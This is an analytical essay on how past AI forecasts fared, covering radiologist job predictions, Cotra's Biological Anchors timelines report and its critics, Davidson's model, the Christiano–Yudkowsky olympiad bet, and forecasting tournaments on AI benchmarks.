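Radiology is now a stock example in arguments about work. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* presents it as the best evidence that AI won't replace people. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine because their job was the one most clearly at risk, so its survival should make us less worried about other jobs. The comparison works only if radiologists were no better protected than other workers, but they have medical licences, a legal role that is hard to hand to a machine, and customers who want more scans whenever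 scans get cheaper. Hinton thinks growing demand won't protect call-centre workers in the same way, though his interviewer replied that companies were using the time AI saves for longer conversations with customers.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses radiology as evidence about timelines instead. It groups radiology with self-driving cars, walking robots and simulated worms as tasks that should be far easier than AGI but that AI had not mastered after years of work. The essay calls this a "bearish signal" and puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Its evidence about radiology includes a shortage of radiologists and a rise in job advertisements. For the reasons above, these can't show what AI can do.

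The essay's other evidence is better. It cites Kevin Fischer, who won one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology and who said that radiologists can recognize a rare condition after seeing it once, which no one knew how to make a model do. It also lists reasons why good results on medical benchmarks had not carried over to hospitals, such as images of the same patient appearing in both the training and the test data. This evidence supports the modest conclusion that, in 2023, success on a benchmark was a poor guide to how soon AI could do a whole job. It is weaker evidence about later systems, and the essay says a commercial breakthrough in medical imaging would not be surprising.

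The economist quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article thinks most jobs are fairly safe "as long as AI doesn't make this quantum leap" to something like AGI. Most people leave out that condition. On that view, how well radiologists have fared doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because it only shows what happens without AGI.

I think the case best supports a claim about adoption, which is that AI can beat professionals at an important part of their work for years while employers hire more of them. Similarly, a forecast that AI will write most code doesn't imply that companies will need fewer programmers.

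The error also counts against Hinton's judgement, but only on some questions. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses it to argue against fear of AI generally, but a bad forecast about hospital staffing is little evidence about whether very capable AI would be dangerous. It is a better reason to doubt Hinton when he gives dates for the end of an occupation he hasn't studied. Gans and his co-authors studied radiology for their book *Prediction Machines* and found Hinton's prediction about diagnosis compelling. But they listed five jobs that people would still have to do in medical imaging, including choosing the image and overruling the machine, and concluded that his advice about training was not at all obvious.

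## The Biological Anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out her forecast in a report of more than 200 pages, with a working model whose assumptions readers could change. People usually cite the forecast as a single date, 2050. Cotra seems to have expected this, because when she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting only its key graphics on Twitter.

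In his post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander calls the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways but says its forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because of one bad input. A reply on LessWrong says that Cotra was simply wrong and that her method could not have worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the thirty-year median became Open Philanthropy's own belief and led it to misdirect its money (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025).

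### From biology to a date

Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated that the Industrial Revolution made the world economy grow ten times as fast. The economy now grows 2% to 3% a year, so she required software that would raise growth to 20% to 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Alexander and Yudkowsky both write "AGI" when they describe her forecast, though AGI is an easier standard to meet by most definitions.

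Her model compares the computing needed to train such a system with the computing that somebody could afford. It measures computing in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra estimated the number from six biological comparisons, or anchors. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes her medians:

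| Anchor | Comparison | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
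| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the computing animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Training on longer tasks takes more compute because each whole task gives the network only one example to learn from. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The combined estimate had a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The estimate covered more than twenty orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called the report a big step but expressed doubt that its arguments should make anyone much less uncertain.

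To estimate what training run a company could afford, Cotra forecast the price of computing, how much companies would spend on a run, and the progress of algorithms, which reduces the computing needed for a given result. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two years for the medium, long and evolution anchors, and every three to three and a half years for the others. She capped the total reduction at levels ranging from 100-fold for the anchors that required the least computing to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

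On the medium-horizon anchor, for example, five halvings would cut the median requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³³ in 2030. The model then estimates the probability that a company could pay for the training run in 2030. It repeats this calculation for every anchor and year, then combines the results using the weight given to each anchor.

### The full distribution

The output is a probability for each year, of which these are a few:

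| By the year | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2053 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI | 5% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 50% | 78% |

The Biological Anchors report estimated when training transformative AI would become affordable, and someone would still have to build the system. The most likely individual years were 2038 to 2045, about a decade before the median. The report gave a 22% chance that nobody would be able to afford the training this century.

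In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded the result to a 15% chance by 2036 and a median near 2050. She said both figures had been close to her overall beliefs in 2020, but by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, though for an easier milestone than transformative AI.

Nobody can yet score Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. A rival who gave it a 40% chance would beat her by 1.4 bits on the logarithmic score if it arrives by then, and lose to her by 0.5 bits if it doesn't. Those differences are modest, given that the two forecasters' medians might be fifteen years apart.

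In a reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett says the report's timelines have not been falsified and that his own median for transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, is around 2045. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and says the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a conditional median of 2050.

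### Davidson's successor model

Tom Davidson published a new version of the model for Open Philanthropy in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a later model, explains that Davidson estimated the computing power AGI would need in the same way as Cotra, but also accounted for the work that AI systems would do on AI research before AGI arrived.

Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Open Philanthropy's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. As AI systems cross that gap, they take over more of the research, so the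 next system arrives sooner. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

### Growth of 2.4, 3.6 or 10.7 times a year

John Crox's 2025 report card checked Davidson's assumptions against data from the research institute Epoch AI, and Alexander's post-mortem relies on it. According to the Epoch figures Alexander gives, the physical computing available for training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year.

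The 3.6 is almost certainly a mistake, because it is Epoch's figure for physical computing alone. The growth settings that Crox lists for Davidson's model multiply to about 2.4, which he rounds up to 2.5. Cotra's text also suggests a mistake. It has the requirement halving every two to three and a half years, which means algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. To reach 3.6 overall, physical computing would have to grow almost threefold a year, compared with a factor of 1.9 in Davidson's settings.

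The median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude above the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor in training compute.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
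| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Only 2.4 gives a date near the one Cotra published.

### Was it one parameter?

Alexander mostly blames algorithms, which he says improved by 200% a year when Cotra and Davidson had expected about 30%. Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the model's four main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The computing needed to do this had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

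Cotra then assumed slower progress than that, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas transformative AI might need advances on several problems at once. But later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and algorithms for the most advanced AI improved much faster, so she should have adjusted her estimate toward faster progress.

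Even so, algorithms explain only a little over half of the gap between 2.4 and 10.7. If Cotra had got only algorithms right, effective compute would have grown 5.5 times a year and the simple calculation would give 2036. If she had got only physical computing right, it would give 2038. Alexander concedes near the end of his post that two parameters needed correcting, but he concludes that one bad estimate "can ruin the whole project".

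Alexander's account of Crox's result also omits one of Crox's two changes. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. In Crox's own account, faster growth moves the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from his judgement that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, which led him to cut the computing needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He calls this the more debatable of the two changes. So the 2030 date depends partly on replacing the biology-based estimate, which is the part Alexander thinks held up.

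Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model would also require raising her limit on total progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach the thousandfold reduction in compute she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years.

Alexander's claim that the choice of anchor mattered less than the growth rate is better supported. Starting from GPT-3, effective compute reaches the six anchors' median requirements between 2033 and 2067 if it grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and between 2025 and 2037 if it grows by a factor of 10.7. These dates ignore Cotra's ceilings and assume that spending keeps rising at the same pace, which Crox doubts will last much beyond 2030. On the faster schedule, effective compute has already reached the lifetime anchor's median requirement, but transformative AI hasn't arrived.

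Cotra forecast spending well. She expected a billion-dollar training run in 2025, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million to train. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with superforecasters' answers in a 2022 tournament. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

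Ajeya Cotra's worst mistake in the report may have been how she handled uncertainty. About two years after it came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that she had entered the trends in hardware prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. Her uncertainty about biology covered twenty orders of magnitude, but she allowed almost none for the growth rates that most affected the date. This helps explain why the model gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

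### Whether the method could work at all

Yudkowsky had rejected the approach in 2021. He did not accept that the amount of computing done by brains or evolution shows how much a machine built on other principles would need, and he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also cited Platt's Law, which says that AI forecasts put strong AI thirty years away, because 2050 was exactly thirty years away when Cotra published. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he sums up his answer to her as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", adding that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

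The LessWrong reply to Alexander sides with Yudkowsky. It notes that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and argues that Cotra should have taken this as a sign that the anchor was meaningless. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. The reply compares this to trusting an economist whose growth forecast allows for the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other, because the two average out. Averaging removes random error, but it doesn't correct estimates that measure the wrong thing.

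That is a good objection to the evolution anchor, but a weaker one to the medium-horizon anchor, which gives nearly the same date on its own. One defender of the report admits the argument behind it is "kind of crazy" in absolute terms. The argument assumes that human technology falls short of nature by roughly the same margin in different fields, and the written support he knows of is an eight-page document. He still prefers it to every other AI forecasting method people have tried.

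Yudkowsky's prediction of a new kind of AI is easier to check. Since 2024 companies have made large gains from test-time compute, the computing a model does while it works on an answer. The LessWrong reply argues that this is "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky was talking about. Each earlier GPT model took about a hundred times as much computing to train as the one before, but GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so something else must have driven much of the improvement. Even the reply's author says the change doesn't feel quite like a paradigm shift. Alexander accepts that something changed in 2024 but thinks it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply agrees with him, because letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

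Alexander seems right that test-time compute did not cause the error in Cotra's date. Epoch's growth rates are for training, so effective compute would have grown faster than she forecast even if nobody had built a reasoning model. But test-time compute counts against his broader claim that her framework captured how AI improves, because the framework had no term for it.

Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning would not pay off until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then. His case for shorter timelines therefore did not depend only on a new kind of AI. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, and that deep learning paid off early.

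The method also gave very different dates to different users. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, people are starting from an intuition and choosing parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. His experience suggests that the model helped identify which assumptions people disagreed about. It is also a reason not to treat the date as independent of those assumptions.

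### Open Philanthropy and the thirty-year view

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked people to correct his view of how Open Philanthropy had used the report. He believed that the foundation and effective altruists at Oxford had held median timelines of thirty years or more and put the chance of AI ruin at 10% or less. He also believed that these views had determined funding and received publicity at the expense of better ones. He asked for evidence from before ChatGPT's release that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Open Philanthropy's funding mattered because the foundation probably had most of the money in AI safety, as Alexander estimated in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

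The replies partly support him on who held the thirty-year view. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, quoted the position he published in 2021, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was therefore later than Cotra's, though he now gives transformative AI more than a 50% chance by about 2031. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that the foundation funded, agreed that if one had to ascribe a belief to the foundation in 2020, a median of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be fair. He added that this left out a great deal of detail.

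Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford was less well supported. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their timelines. Their eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, said that his own timelines had been wrong but that he didn't speak for Oxford. He also said that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

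Open Philanthropy does not seem to have adopted the date formally. Cotra wrote in her covering note that her conclusions "don't reflect Open Phil's 'institutional view' yet". *Draft report on AI timelines*, the version she allowed on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". The foundation also published other estimates. The researcher from CHAI recalled that one report gave much longer timelines than Cotra's, while Davidson's gave shorter ones. Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but somebody who had worked on the report said that its basic model already existed by December 2021.

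A report can become an organization's position without a formal decision. Yudkowsky says that staff told him in person that Cotra's views were representative and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. Karnofsky publicly defended the analysis. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared disputes over its details to disputes among climate scientists, which he said were no reason to dismiss the broad picture. Epoch AI reported that people were already using the results in work on AI governance, although few had probably read the whole document.

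One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously. They asked for confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without seeing the danger. If this account is accurate, the public discussion made AI seem further away than some of the foundation's advisers believed, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity.

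### The 10% chance by 2036

The replies are strongest on grants. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was an important part of why AI risk was such a high priority. He told Yudkowsky that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed plenty to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time considering what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. The researcher from CHAI recalled that Open Philanthropy staff once refused to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to adapt to it.

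Yudkowsky had said in advance that giving a 10% chance by 2036 was no excuse. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as others start moving to the lifeboats. Someone replied that this passenger had also been one of the main people preparing the boats. Yudkowsky answered that grants from people who think the danger is distant tend to produce harmful papers, partly because researchers know "where their bread is buttered". For example, he said, a funder could hire supposed superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter questioned the figure because the tournament report implied at least 5%. The commenter added that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than the foundation's own staff did, so they were hardly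 telling it what it wanted to hear. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. Apart from Karnofsky's 2016 statement, the foundation's defenders relied mostly on memory.

Even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 can matter for funding. Suppose a grant would do ten times as much good if transformative AI comes by 2036 as it would if AI comes later. With Cotra's 15%, the early scenario contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value, and the later one contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Nearly two thirds of the expected value therefore comes from an outcome the funder thinks unlikely. A median of 2050 is a poor guide to which grants a funder will make, so Yudkowsky's inference from the foundation's timelines to its spending is weak.

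His argument is stronger for readers outside the foundation. Somebody who hears only that Open Philanthropy expects AI in 2050 can't do this calculation, because they haven't been told the 15% figure. A student choosing a career might reasonably decide there was plenty of time.

The date also becomes harder to revise. Cotra cut ten years from her median within two years of publishing it, but an organization that never formally adopted a date has no occasion to withdraw one. People were still arguing about the 2020 figure in 2025. The researcher from CHAI says some communities had meanwhile deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views. When a funder, its grantees and their readers all say 2050, they may seem to be several forecasters who agree, even if most are repeating Cotra.

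## The mathematics olympiad and other forecasts that were too slow

Many people now think Cotra's forecast of 2050 is too late, but nobody can check it yet. Some other forecasts have already proved too slow, and people quote them as evidence that experts underestimate AI. A common example is about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each.

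### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a near-term event for which their views of AI progress led to different forecasts. They settled on an AI winning an IMO gold medal by 2025. Christiano at first thought 2025 was too early, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%".

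Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The AI had to be built before the contest it attempted, and it had to reach the gold threshold within the human time limits at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6 in most years. Yudkowsky gave no number for that, and his own forecast was for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which allowed several extra months after the last contest. Christiano proposed that the winner get "epistemic credit" instead of money, meaning that others would have reason to trust him a little more.

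He also wrote down what he would conclude if an AI won gold. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. It would also suggest that his error bars were too narrow in general. If the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would change his estimates in the same direction, but by less. Silver or bronze would not change them at all. He thought even a gold would be little evidence of whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

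Yudkowsky published no matching list. In a comment, he stressed that he and Christiano had reached the olympiad question only after he had named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends, or $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could be badly wrong too, but found nothing that would be resolved in time.

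The logarithmic score shows how lopsided the olympiad question was (lower is better):

| | Bits, if an AI wins gold | Bits, if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 2.64 | 0.25 |

A gold medal puts Yudkowsky one bit ahead of Christiano, because he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. Without one, Yudkowsky would have finished 0.13 bits behind, since his 84% for that outcome was only slightly below Christiano's 92%. Christiano would therefore need nearly eight such wins to make up for one loss. That is fair if his 8% is right, because he would then win about eleven times for each loss. Yudkowsky's forecast had the better expected score if the true chance of a gold medal was above about 12%.

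People who say that Yudkowsky predicted the gold medal leave out his odds, which were about five to one against it. He scored 2.64 bits, much worse than the 1 bit he would have got for saying 50%. He beat Christiano because Christiano gave a gold medal an even lower probability.

One bit is also weak evidence about whom to trust. Christiano first wrote that someone who had weighted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky double weight if he won their bet. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano then moved his rule to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

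Other people gave higher probabilities in 2022. One commenter said 30%, based on intuition, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. A trader reported betting a public prediction market on the question down from 58% to 40%, which he considered good value. Nobody had asked experts in general for a forecast, so the case is a weak example of experts as a group being too slow.

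### Five problems out of six

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its language models had solved the first five problems of that year's IMO and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule.

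Before the contest, Christiano posted conditions for conceding on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold. Partial credit would not count. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred full attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He later confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and the market resolved to yes.

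Many people treated the result as a victory for Yudkowsky and a landmark for AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), called it "a big deal", mainly because OpenAI said it had used general methods and no outside tools. He thought the bet's outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That is generous to Christiano, because he had also made a separate forecast for gold and it lost, although his 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up in 2025.

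Others considered the news less significant. TheBayesian (2025) wrote in *TheBayesian's Shortform* that Google's gold "shouldn't be much of an update", since the problems were unusually easy and the company's specialized 2024 system might have solved them. OpenAI's use of an ordinary reasoning model surprised him more. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that contest results depend heavily on the conditions. A student who might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold with several days per problem, or with teammates whose best answer the team leader submits. He declined to comment on any result whose developers had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

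Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the most detailed case for a small update. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five solved problems were rated from 5 to 25, and problem 6 was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. In May a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, so five of the IMO problems were rated easier than one a model had already solved, and the sixth was rated much harder. Epoch did see progress in reliability, because each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

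Epoch AI asked what the medal added to what people already knew in the summer of 2025, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts more than three years earlier. Much of the surprise came in between. According to figures quoted by Mowshowitz, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Depending on which of these medians they quote, people can argue that forecasters were 18 years too slow or that they were nearly right.

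*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records a purchase in the Manifold market at more than 80% in early 2025, but the price fell to 45% at some point before the results. Mowshowitz's remark that prediction markets "thought gold this year was unlikely" is only just true of the lower price.

Christiano's 8% already allowed for an easy paper, so an easy paper doesn't excuse it. In 2022 he wrote that one of the four contests would probably suit machines, and that this possibility accounted for most of his estimate. In the comments, a former judge at a similar competition argued that a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The 2025 models got the same score and failed on the same kind of problem, although they were not the specialized programs he had in mind.

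Christiano attributed part of his error to people overestimating the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had competed in the olympiad himself) and to Yudkowsky naturally picking the answer he disagreed with most. He thought part of the mistake was "not really about AI forecasting", because he had revised his first, far more extreme estimates within a week, before AI had advanced at all. But he attributed most of the miss to public progress in AI mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

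### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put the olympiad question to a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

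The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred. Besides the olympiad, the questions covered three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

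| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts' forecast of 8.6% was almost the same as the one on which Christiano lost his bet with Yudkowsky. On the logarithmic score, Christiano would have beaten the superforecasters by 1.8 bits, nearly twice the margin by which he lost to Yudkowsky, even though the superforecasters made their forecasts later and with more information.

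The superforecasters' 2.3% is between the 1% that Yudkowsky gave in the argument about Open Philanthropy and the commenter's correction of at least 5%. It supports Yudkowsky's general point about that question, but neither he nor the commenter mentioned how the superforecasters did on the tournament's other questions.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The full results do not support the conclusion that experts forecast better than superforecasters, which people will draw if they hear only the AI results.

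Both groups also expected far too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000. The machines removed about 10,000 tonnes.

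In both fields, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own technology, which would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to show whether this explanation is right, but they make it hard to credit the experts' better AI scores to knowledge alone.

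Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change therefore worked well on most questions, but it may be why superforecasters did so badly on the few where a great deal changed. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the current trend.

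### 12.7% forecast, 50.3% achieved

People's favourite pair of numbers to quote comes from an earlier contest on the same benchmarks. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked for the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. As he reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, up from 6.9%. The best system reached 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, and at the time Steinhardt had thought even that date too optimistic.

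Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have hurt them on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. But he had also paid a second team with a strong record, Samotsvety Forecasting, which had no such limit. The actual MATH result of 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026, four years after that result.

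The size of the miss also depended on a coincidence of timing. Google published the 50.3% result from its Minerva model, up from a record of about 7%, on the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters' 12.7% would have counted as slightly too optimistic, and until the following June the example would have shown forecasters overestimating progress.

The two numbers spread quickly. During the 2022 tournament, one participant quoted "50.3% accuracy vs. 12.7% predicted" as a warning not to underestimate progress. The next year, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper used the case on the blog Planned Obsolescence to argue that language models had surprised nearly everyone. They described the MATH and MMLU results but not Steinhardt's other two benchmarks, on which AI had advanced somewhat faster than forecast at recognizing video and somewhat more slowly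 at recognizing images altered to fool the program.

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though he had no advance predictions to check. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students at the time, provides anecdotal support. Wei had forecast a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that month he was leading the OpenAI team whose model won olympiad gold. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls that he had also considered that result "really unlikely in 2025" when he joined the company.

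For the second round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress there. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did, while the MMLU result was again far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters gave. He judged that the tournament's AI experts were also doing better than its superforecasters, the reverse of his impression a year earlier.

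Steinhardt's explanation was that the experts' earlier "forecasts" had been informal remarks in hallways, but they were now giving numbers in public with some money at stake. He also said that experts who volunteer forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't.

Sarma and colleagues' later account of the second round includes the researchers' improvement but not the slow progress on altered images. The 2025 paper *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that "experts underpredicted progress even more" than the forecasters, and cites the 2023 post. In that post, Steinhardt describes this as his earlier impression and reports that the new results showed the opposite.

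### Whether experts always underestimate AI

Forecasts of AI progress have not "always" been too slow. Steinhardt's slightly high MATH forecast and the altered images are two exceptions. Cotra and Piper also note that progress in games and robotics was slower than AI researchers expected in the 2016 survey, while progress on language tasks was faster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which benchmark forecasts were about right. The early predictions of Simon and Minsky, and Hinton's about radiologists, all overestimated progress. A more defensible claim is that in 2021 and 2022 most forecasters expected too little from language models on written tests.

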